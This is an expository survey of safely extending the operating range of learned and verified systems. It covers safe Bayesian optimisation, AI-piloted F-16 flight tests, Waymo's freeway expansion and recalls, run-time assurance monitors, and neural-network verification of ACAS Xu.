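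In each round, the algorithm looks for the policy with the largest region that passes this check, collects data at an informative point from which the system can still recover, and updates the model. Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural network this way to balance a simulated pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. Like the verifier-based guarantees discussed later, the method checks a condition in a model, but here the model improves as data come in. The user must supply a first policy that works near the goal, a suitable Lyapunov function and reliable error bounds.

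### The bounds are often guesses

In the original SafeOpt paper, the formula for β is so cautious that it is almost useless in practice. At the tenth trial, with δ at 5 percent and low values for the other quantities, it gives intervals of about 211 standard deviations either way. A later formula in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* is much tighter:

$$\beta = B + 4\sigma_n\sqrt{\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)}$$

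where σ_n describes the noise and γ how much the measurements so far could reveal about the function. If B is 1, σ_n is 0.1 and γ is 1, β is about 1.9. If B is really 5, β should be 5.9.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, finds that in most practical applications, users skip the calculation and set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. This often voids the guarantee, although the result may still be usefully cautious. The review also mentions a project that had safety violations because its Gaussian process had the wrong settings.

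Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive B from what they usually know about a system. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes their group's experiments with the usual guess of 2 for β. They generated 100 random functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, the confidence band failed to contain the whole function for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with huge differences between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, giving it the right kernel and a valid L. Even under these favourable conditions, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs.

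Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on L and a limit on the noise. Its rule is essentially the 50-knot calculation above. The user can then choose β freely, because it affects only how efficiently the algorithm searches. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies the method to a car's controller. Engineers can discuss L in physical terms and may be able to get it from a simulation. But any trials on the real system to estimate L must already be safe, and a wrong L leads directly to the 50-knot error.

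Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate B, the bound on the function's norm, from the data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and bases the bound on the largest norms. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the bound was too low for only two. They also ran SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. It tried unsafe settings when B was 1, and was too cautious to find the best setting in the time available when B was 25. Their own algorithm found the best setting safely, and later tuned a real pendulum in 30 trials without a safety violation.

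The weak point is the assumption that the real function resembles the random ones. Even if it does, the settings used in the experiments guarantee only about an 89 percent probability of a run with no violations, which may be acceptable for a laboratory pendulum but not for a crewed aircraft.

The next version, from Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, does not need B. It again draws random functions that fit the data, but uses their highest and lowest values directly as the confidence band. The algorithm calculates how many functions it needs. In one example, a standard formula required 21,338 functions, while the improved method needed 674 for its final band and 1,877 in total. It tuned the real pendulum in 20 trials with no violation. However, its guarantee applies to each trial separately, at 90 percent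 in these experiments. If each trial independently had the 10 percent chance of a violation that this allows, only about one in eight 20-trial runs would be free of violations. The actual share is probably much higher, but the theorem doesn't show that.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts β during the run. Each violation makes the algorithm more cautious and each safe trial makes it slightly less so, in proportions set to aim for a target violation rate. If the target is 5 percent, one violation balances 19 safe trials. This could work well for film recommendations, which Sui and colleagues also tried, since a bad suggestion does little harm. It is unsuitable for flight tests because it relies partly on failures to find the right level of caution.

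### Too many variables

SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of settings. With 100 values per variable, the quadrotor's two variables give 10,000 combinations, but five variables would give 10 billion. LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO, searches a continuous range instead of a list. Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 algorithm places small grids around the settings it has already tried. In robot simulations with six and eight variables, it improved performance safely, while SafeOpt barely explored.

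These methods reduce the computation, but each test still covers only nearby settings. If one test can clear a quarter of a variable's range, one variable needs four tests, five need at least 1,024 and eight need at least 65,536. An optimiser can ignore most of that space once it has found a good setting, but a team clearing the whole envelope can do so only if it knows enough about the physics to rule out many combinations.

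Calculating a flight envelope is difficult even when the aircraft model is known. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Over-Actuated Aircraft* (Yin, Chu and colleagues, 2020) reports that direct methods had handled only four dimensions. Yin, Chu and colleagues reached seven by simulating large numbers of random flights.

### Abrupt limits

All these step rules based on L assume that the safety function changes gradually. Tokmak and colleagues give a simple case in which it doesn't, where a disturbance is multiplied by a factor a at every time step. After 100,000 time steps, the disturbance has almost vanished if a is 0.9999, but has grown about 22,000-fold if a is 1.0001. A safety function based on the final size of the disturbance would need an enormous L, so the rules would permit only tiny steps.

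The number a can change smoothly, however, and so can damping, which measures much the same thing. An engineer can therefore see the limit coming by using damping as the safety function instead of recording only whether the wing survived. This helps with some kinds of flutter but not with a wing that stalls with little warning, because there may be no known quantity that declines gradually.

A Gaussian process with a standard kernel also represents jumps badly. In their 2026 paper, Tokmak and colleagues show that their random functions can include jumps. They drew functions made of sudden steps, and the resulting band contained a test function with jumps, but they did not use the band to choose safe trials. The more likely jumps are under the model, the closer the next permitted setting has to be to one already tested.

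## Extending the range of AI pilots and driverless cars

The algorithms in the previous section mostly tune a few numbers on a simulated or laboratory robot. Engineers have also extended the operating range of much larger learned systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data. In two well-documented cases, US Air Force test pilots let software fly an F-16 fighter in mock combat, and Waymo moved its driverless taxis from city streets onto freeways. Both teams extended the range in planned stages. A pilot aboard the fighter could take over from the software, but the taxis had nobody at the wheel. In November 2026, California barred the taxis from its freeways.

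### An AI pilot in a real fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 fighter that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019. In August 2020, AI agents fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the agents first flew the real aircraft in early December 2022. Three companies and a university laboratory loaded different algorithms into the X-62A, which made several flights over several days at Edwards. The opponents and weapons were still simulated, so a misjudged attack couldn't hit anyone. On each flight the team ran many test points from different starting conditions, with a safety pilot ready to take control.

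The team then moved on to a real opponent, a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres before progressing to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, leaving a safety pilot who first noticed a mistake at that distance almost no time to correct it.

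The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024). The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, an agent that needed the safety pilot to take over on one flight in eight would have had about a 6 percent chance of completing them all without a takeover. Officials declined to say how often the AI won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the purpose was to show that a team could test such agents safely.

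ACE skipped one stage. The original plan was to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first, but the program went straight to the X-62A, which Hefron said saved a year or more. A strict build-up would have kept the smaller aircraft. The shortcut was still defensible, because a small drone handles differently from an F-16 and the X-62A already had safety pilots who could disconnect the AI.

Hefron also said that the first flights had no major problems but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. He didn't say what the differences were, though another team would need to know their kind and size to judge how far it could trust its own simulator.

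### A different pilot on almost every flight

Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. According to Defense News, engineers sometimes uploaded new software during a flight.

This undermines the assumption in ordinary envelope expansion that the aircraft stays much the same from one test point to the next. A crew that has cleared Mach 0.8 relies on that when it goes on to Mach 0.9. Even the slight changes that the X-59's team made to its control software during testing raised the question of which test points to repeat, and the ACE team was repeatedly changing the AI pilot itself.

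Retraining is also harder to check than an ordinary software change. With conventional code, an engineer can at least look up which functions use an edited line. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, and further training usually adjusts many of them at once. An agent that practises close passes may therefore start to behave differently in gentle turns that it previously flew well.

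The direct remedy is to repeat the old test points after each retraining. If a team had cleared 200 points and each took five minutes to fly, repeating them all would take almost 17 hours. Repeating them in simulation would avoid those flight hours, but the first ACE flights had just shown that the simulator didn't quite match the aircraft.

The case for continuing therefore has to rest mainly on protections that do not depend on the agent. Kohler writes that high risk and a lack of independent control historically kept machine learning out of such systems. The X-62A's safety pilots had independent control because they could disengage the AI whatever it was doing.

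### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance automates part of the safety pilot's job. A monitor tracks the main controller and switches to a simpler, trusted controller when a safety limit is near. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) presents this as the most likely near-term route to certifying neural-network controllers, until engineers can prove more about the networks.

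A simple version repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command. It can be a neural network, a human, or anything else that is difficult to verify.
2. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict whether the backup could still recover if the vehicle followed that command until the next check.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the switching rule gives control to the backup controller, which performs a simple manoeuvre such as braking or pulling up.
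5. When the vehicle is safely away from the limit, the primary controller may get control back.

The switch has to come early enough for the backup to work. For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, the switching distance is

$$d_{\text{switch}} = v\,t_{\text{delay}} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and t_delay the longest possible time between reaching the switching distance and starting to slow down. The warehouse vehicle from the first section drives at 2 metres per second and needs 1 metre to brake on a dry floor. Suppose the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every tenth of a second, and the brakes take another tenth to engage. The vehicle can travel 0.4 metres in that time, so the monitor has to switch at 1.4 metres.

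On the wet floor, braking alone takes 2 metres, so the monitor has to switch to the backup 2.4 metres from the obstacle. A monitor still set for a dry floor will not switch until 1.4 metres, and in the worst case the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. This can happen even if the neural network does nothing unusual. Extending the vehicle's operating range therefore requires extending the operating range of the monitor and the backup too.

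Switching too early interrupts useful work. The F-16 has had an automatic ground-avoidance system, Auto GCAS, since 2014. It contains no machine learning, and the human pilot is the primary controller. Its designers made it wait until after a human would have pulled up, so that it would not interfere with missions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. The switch has to happen after the last moment a pilot would normally act but before the last moment the aircraft can recover, and engineers need a good model of the recovery to time it.

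The backup needs its own tests. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network flies in formation with another aircraft. Altitude limits rule out hitting the ground, there is no adversary, and the team simulates every scenario beforehand. To test collision avoidance and staying inside a boundary, the team plans to use a scripted controller as well as the neural network. The script is a good idea because it can deliberately fly at a limit. A well-trained network might seldom go near one, and the team would then learn little about the backup.

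### Correcting the command gradually

A monitor can also adjust a command without taking over completely. A common way to do this uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit. The filter changes the command as little as it can while keeping

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a number the engineers choose. If h is the height above a minimum altitude and α is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 500 feet per second when it is 5,000 feet above the minimum, but only at 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above.

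An aircraft descending at exactly the permitted rate must slow its descent at a rate of α²h. At 5,000 feet that is 50 feet per second squared, or about 1.6 g on top of the 1 g of level flight. Raising α to 0.2 to allow steeper dives would quadruple the extra acceleration. The aircraft would then need more than 7 g in total, which most aircraft cannot withstand, so the filter would not protect them.

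*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) deals with this by combining the filter with a backup controller that respects the aircraft's control limits. The researchers developed the method on a simplified aircraft model. To test whether it would carry over to a more detailed one, they simulated the X-62 using a model based on flight-test data, with the aircraft controlled by a neural network. The simulated X-62 began heading toward another aircraft and had to evade it.

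A filter of this type has since flown on the real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of tests in which the filter completed all 14 test points, including some where pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so these flights did not test the filter with an AI agent. Pilots looking for weaknesses provide a demanding test, but a neural network might issue rapid sequences of commands that no human would.

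### AI-flown aircraft in 2026

By 2026, AI agents had flown intercepts as well as dogfights. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents on the X-62 made 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor pod. Relying on a sensor adds limits beyond speed and altitude. Cloud can block infrared, for example, so an agent that has flown safely in clear weather may face unfamiliar conditions at the same speed and altitude in cloud. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes two test programmes that the school ran in parallel, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS, in which the aircraft followed AI commands within limits that its users had set.

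On July 16, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 under human supervision at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A programme called VENOM has converted this aircraft and others from the ordinary fleet, whereas there is only one X-62. An agent's record on the X-62 is useful evidence for the VENOM aircraft, but the computers and the links to the controls may differ. Moving an agent from the X-62 to a VENOM aircraft extends its operating range even at speeds it has already flown.

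### Where a driverless car may drive

The operating range of a driverless car is called its operational design domain, and it usually specifies places, types of road, speeds and weather. An early commercial permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Waymo to operate in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, including in rain and light fog.

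Waymo needs approval from two agencies to carry passengers in a larger area of California. The DMV approved one large expansion of the domain on November 21, 2025. Waymo submitted the matching passenger safety plan to the state's Public Utilities Commission in January 2026, and the commission approved it on August 14, almost nine months after the DMV's decision (CPUC, 2026). As at Edwards, people outside the project make the formal decision, but the California agencies approve a whole domain, while an Edwards commander approves a particular set of test points with a required build-up.

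Waymo's own process has smaller steps. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads.

### Onto the freeway

*From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) reports that by January 2024, Waymo's trucks and cars had driven millions of miles on freeways with a specialist on board. The company then announced freeway trips without a driver in Phoenix, for employees only. A year later, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that employees would also be the first to ride on Los Angeles freeways.

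Waymo's public freeway service began on November 12, 2025, in the San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles areas. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that riders who had opted in to new features got access first and that others would get it gradually. The service later expanded to Miami and Austin, bringing the total to five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

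Each of these stages changes something different, though together they look like a flight-test build-up. Removing the specialist takes away the person who could deal with an unforeseen hazard. Replacing employees with members of the public changes who is at risk inside the car, but doesn't change the danger to a road worker in a closed lane.

Opening the service to the public also brings many more trips, so rare situations turn up more often. Suppose a car encounters a confusing lane closure once in 20,000 freeway trips. A trial of 1,000 employee trips would have about a 5 percent chance of including one. A public service making 2,000 trips a day would encounter one every ten days on average.

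### Closed lanes

The problem in 2026 was confusing closures. The spring events below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The autumn figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | One drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix | A company safety committee began its review on April 20 |
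| April 19 | Five more did the same | The committee restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place |
| May 18 | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New restrictions on May 19, and a recall decision on June 8 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents | Freeway driving was still going on when the next incidents happened |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane incidents | The DMV's freeway ban took effect on November 11 |

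In the spring, the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo changed the software to recognise the zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down near them. It also improved its advance information about planned closures. Waymo began the update on June 16 and started to resume freeway operations on June 25. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29, so it may have been gradual.

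The November incidents came after those corrections. The DMV also cited a car that appeared to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break, in which police slow all lanes. It called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. On November 19 it filed a recall, which Rivers puts at 4,488 vehicles. For now, the remedy is to stay off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and had reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

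Under the rules at Edwards, a team must put a test on hold when an aircraft behaves worse than predicted. If Waymo had restricted freeway driving in Phoenix right after April 11, it could have prevented the five events on April 19. Responding quickly is more important with a fleet, because all the cars run much the same software and can repeat a mistake within hours. A taxi company can't halt everything for each odd event, but a car driving past closure signs into a construction zone is a clear case for a restriction. After May 18, Waymo did act within a day.

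### How much driving would show that a fix works?

The ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Incident-free driving alone would be a slow way to show this. Waymo's cars had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. If a fix were meant to cut that rate to a tenth, the fleet would need about 109 days without an incident to support the claim with 95 percent confidence, assuming that incidents happen independently and the amount of driving stays the same.

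The true figure is probably higher, because the incidents came in clusters. In June, nine days passed between the start of the update and the first return to freeways. Waymo presumably also tested the software in simulation or on closed courses, but nine days on the road without an incident would have been weak evidence that the update worked. Sending cars with specialists through as many closures as possible would test the software much faster than waiting for cars to encounter closures by chance.

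Rivers cites Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Claims Journal reports that the company compares itself with statistically comparable human benchmarks. The choice of benchmark matters because human crash rates vary with the road, the time of day and the driver.

Even with a fair benchmark, the total could hide a problem in a newly opened part of the range. Suppose a fleet has 95 percent fewer crashes per mile than humans on city streets but twice as many on freeways, where it drives 1 percent of its miles. If human drivers crash equally often per mile on both, the fleet's overall figure is still 93 percent fewer. The autumn's closed-lane events would not count in a crash statistic because they caused no collisions. They are more like the G650's two uncommanded rolls, which also did no damage.

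### An update that changed a cleared behaviour

The clearest case of an update changing behaviour inside an existing range involves Waymo's cars and school buses. US drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's software had a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature had not caused problems with stopping for school buses before a software release on August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.

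With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known event on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix between November 5 and 17. The cars received 12 citations, and Waymo reported no collisions.

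The streets and the buses were the same as before, so a list of approved places, speeds and weather would have shown no change. A test of the prediction software on its own might have shown an improvement. To find the fault, Waymo had to test the whole car in a situation it had previously handled correctly. For the same reason, flight-test engineers rerun old test points after correcting a model.

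In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. But the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and a year has passed since the fix, so a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Still, if the violations had other causes, the fix would not have removed them.

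### Why roads are hard to put in order

A flight-test team can usually tell which of two speeds is higher, even if it can't rank every combination of speed and load. For driverless cars, it is often unclear which of two road situations is more demanding. A freeway has higher speeds than a city street but normally has no pedestrians or crossing traffic, so miles driven on one are only partial evidence of how a car will perform on the other.

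Hazards can also depend on a combination of conditions, as in the high-speed turn that killed Apt in the X-2. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Testing in rain at low speed and on dry roads at high speed would not have revealed this. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA. This shrank the cars' operating range, whereas SafeOpt's safe set never shrinks.

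Some road hazards have no obvious scale. One of the November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Engineers could hide the officer for half a second, then one second, then two, and watch how the car behaves, but somebody first has to think of varying how long the officer is hidden. Nobody at Bell had thought of building up rotor speed in the same way.

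A construction crew can also change conditions overnight on a road where the cars have driven safely for months. A car there is still in an approved county, below the speed limit and in good weather, but people are now working in the lane it used yesterday. If the cones are confusing, the car may have no direct sign that its operating range has changed.

In both the school-bus and freeway faults, the software also gave priority to the wrong one of two reasonable aims. It moved to avoid blocking a bus when it should have stayed put, and it entered a closed lane to avoid another freeway hazard. A test matrix that lists only roads, speeds and weather would miss such conflicts between aims. The team would have to set them up on purpose, for instance by stopping a car in front of a school bus with its lights flashing and checking that the car stays there.

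## Extending the operating range of a verified AI system

When the Air Force and Waymo extended the range of their systems, they relied on tests, fallbacks and outside approval. A verified AI system also has a proof, which should make its range easier to control because anyone can read the proof's assumptions and see where the range ends. But a proof can't establish that its assumptions are true, so somebody still has to check them with something like flight testing.

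### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses "guaranteed safe AI" for systems whose world model, safety specification and verifier together produce a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to predict each one exactly. For a pedestrian, it might allow any walking speed up to 3 metres per second in any direction, without giving probabilities. The verifier must then confirm that the system is safe in every case the model allows.

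Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests are near the bottom, automated searches for failures rank higher, and a proof short enough for people to read is at the top. In their view, only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. They grade world models separately, so a system can combine an excellent verifier with a poor world model.

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds work on these ideas. It originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks from other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme has since changed course because AI advanced faster than its planners had projected. In her May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann explains that ARIA moved £18 million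 from training specialised models to building verification tools. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and will concentrate on cybersecurity first. That is a sensible place to start, since software's inputs are much easier to describe than a road or a factory. The change also means the programme, which ends in late 2027, will probably produce fewer physical systems whose operating range could be extended.

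### Properties proved for a collision-avoidance system

The ACAS Xu system tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. It can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because that might be too large for certified aircraft computers, engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network's inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds.

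*Reluplex* (2017) describes software that proves properties of these networks over stated input ranges. It searches for an input that violates the property, and if none exists, the property holds. Each of the 300 units in a network outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Checking every combination of these two cases could require up to 2³⁰⁰ checks. The software instead calculates limits on each unit's input, which often rule out one of the cases. It often had to try both cases for only about 10 percent of the units, because the limits then determined which case applied to each of the others.

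| Property | Stated input range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Distance 250–400 feet, both speeds at most 400 feet per second, headings within 0.3 degrees of opposite | Proved for the one network tested |
| Never advise "clear of conflict" for a head-on intruder | Distance 1,500–1,800 feet, drone at 980 feet per second or more, intruder at 960 or more | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
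| Keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold if the intruder is distant and slow | Distance at least 55,948 feet, drone at 1,145 feet per second or more, intruder at 60 or less | Proved for 41 networks; the search timed out on 4 |
| Never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | All distances, angles and speeds | Timed out on the one network tested |

The ranges are given to several decimal places, and most of them are narrow. The software could not handle the property that covered every distance, angle and speed. It also uses ordinary computer arithmetic, with checks that keep rounding errors small but don't strictly guarantee the result.

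A proved property may also matter less than its wording suggests. In the head-on case, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so when they are 1,800 feet apart, they are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the network hasn't already advised a turn, it gives the right kind of advice far too late to prevent a collision.

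### From one output to a whole encounter

To find out whether the system prevents collisions, engineers have to verify the networks together with the aircraft's motion. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before they reached the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to check. They started from every possible near collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backward one second at a time. If no path led back to a starting point outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, the rounded system was safe.

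Over the full range of speeds, they found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks, without any rounding, failed in the same situation. In one case, a faster intruder was coming up from behind and the drone was already moving out of its way. The system then turned the drone back into the intruder's path.

Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried a narrower range in which the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof succeeded after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. When they tried to extend the range down to 950 feet per second, the rounded system was no longer safe. With finer rounding, they found a collision for the original networks at 964.1 feet per second, less than 4 percent below the proved range.

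Random simulation would probably have missed this. In 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were converging vertically, as in that collision, no collision occurred with the drone flying faster than 343 feet per second. A team relying on those simulations could have set a minimum drone speed of 600 feet per second, with what seemed a generous margin, and still have permitted the collision at 964.

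### Where the operating range appears

The range of the successful proof appears in three places.

- **Input bounds.** The drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at up to 1,200.
- **Model assumptions.** The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each instruction immediately.
- **Safety specification.** The aircraft must not be in a near collision at any of the once-a-second checks.

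An operator could leave the proved range in any of these ways. Software can easily detect that the drone has slowed to 950 feet per second, but it can't predict that an intruder will turn. The specification also has a gap, because two aircraft approaching at 2,200 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

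The proof also covers only the system with rounded inputs. If a manufacturer left out the rounding because the networks seemed to work just as well without it, that would be a silent extension, even if the drone stayed within the permitted speed range.

### Checking a larger range without starting again

Re-running a verifier can take a long time. Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove the property about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks. The method in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) reuses parts of the old proof when engineers enlarge a network's input range.

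One of their methods uses a Lipschitz constant, the same kind of limit on the rate of change that SafeOpt uses. Suppose a proof has shown that a network's output stays between 1 and 8, and any output from −10 to 10 is safe. If the new inputs are at most 0.02 away from the old ones, and the output changes by at most 100 times the change in the input, then the output can move by at most 2. It stays between −1 and 10, so the engineers know the larger input range is safe without analysing the network again. If the new inputs were up to 0.03 away, the output might reach 11, and the engineers would need a more precise check.

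Another method examines only the first two layers of the network. If the new inputs produce values there that the old proof already covered, the rest of that proof still applies. On a one-tenth-scale vehicle that used a camera to follow its lane, the quickest check took 0.16 percent of the original verification time. Cheng and Yan also adapt old proofs to slightly retrained networks, which helps when a team retrains a network for new conditions. These checks cover how the network responds to its inputs, but they can't show that the world model is still right in the new conditions.

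### A procedure for extending the range

Combining this work with flight-test practice gives the following procedure.

1. Name the new region. The team writes down the new input bounds, model assumptions and specification, and marks what has changed.
2. Re-run the verifier for the whole new region. If the proof fails, the system does not go there.
3. Predict quantities that the team can measure, such as a stopping distance, and fix a tolerance and a stop criterion.
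4. Operate at the nearest new point, with a fallback that works in those conditions.
5. Compare the measurements with the predictions, even if nothing unsafe happened.
6. Extend the permitted range if they agree. If they don't, correct the model and return to the verifier, or withdraw to a smaller range.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose several of these elements. They want a world model to include the conditions in which it applies, and they want run-time assurance to switch to a backup if there are signs during use that the model is wrong. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. In their example of a driverless car, the full set of rules applies in the scenarios its designers have modelled, and a smaller set of core rules applies everywhere else.

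The rest is inferred from flight testing, including moving to the nearest new point, writing down the tolerance before the trial, and treating an unexplained result as a reason to stop even if it was harmless. The long record of these practices on aircraft doesn't establish that they work for verified AI systems.

The verifier gives an AI team an advantage over a flight-test team because it can check every speed in the new region, including those between test points. The trials therefore mainly have to test the assumptions behind the verification.

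### A vehicle that takes too long to stop

Suppose a robot vehicle has a sensor with a range of 30 metres and must stop with at least 3 metres to spare. It therefore has 27 metres in which to stop. Its world model uses the braking formula from the previous section, with a delay of 0.5 seconds:

$$d(v)=0.5v+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The engineers assume a deceleration a of 5 metres per second squared. At 14 metres per second, the vehicle needs 7 + 19.6 = 26.6 metres to stop. The verifier can therefore prove that 14 metres per second is safe.

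The team has cleared the vehicle to 10 metres per second. At that speed it stopped in 15.7 metres, within the 5 percent tolerance around the predicted 15.0. The next test point is 11 metres per second, with a predicted stopping distance of 17.6 metres. The engineers choose a long, empty track and fit an independent emergency brake that engages if the vehicle is still moving after 20 metres.

The vehicle stops in 18.6 metres, which meets the safety specification with more than 8 metres to spare. The trial would therefore count as a success on a pass-or-fail basis. But the distance is 5.7 percent longer than predicted, and the team may not increase the test speed until it knows why.

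If the brakes are weaker than assumed, the measurement gives

$$a=\frac{11^2}{2(18.6-5.5)}\approx 4.62$$

With this value, the highest safe speed is about 13.6 metres per second. At 14 metres per second, the vehicle would need 28.2 metres and have only 1.8 metres to spare. The original proof was still valid, but it had shown that 14 metres per second is safe if the deceleration is 5 metres per second squared, and the actual deceleration was lower.

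The team could have noticed this sooner, because the stop from 10 metres per second already implied a deceleration of about 4.67 metres per second squared. The tolerance applied to the whole stopping distance, which includes the distance the vehicle covers before it brakes. If the distance before braking was right, the braking distance at 11 metres per second was more than 8 percent too long. A separate tolerance for deceleration would have been more sensitive.

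Weak brakes are one possible explanation. Another is that the brakes are as strong as assumed but act after 0.59 seconds instead of 0.5, which would also give a stopping distance of 18.6 metres at 11 metres per second. Both explanations predict almost the same distance at 12 metres per second, so testing at that speed wouldn't show which is right. The team would do better to record when the brakes engage.

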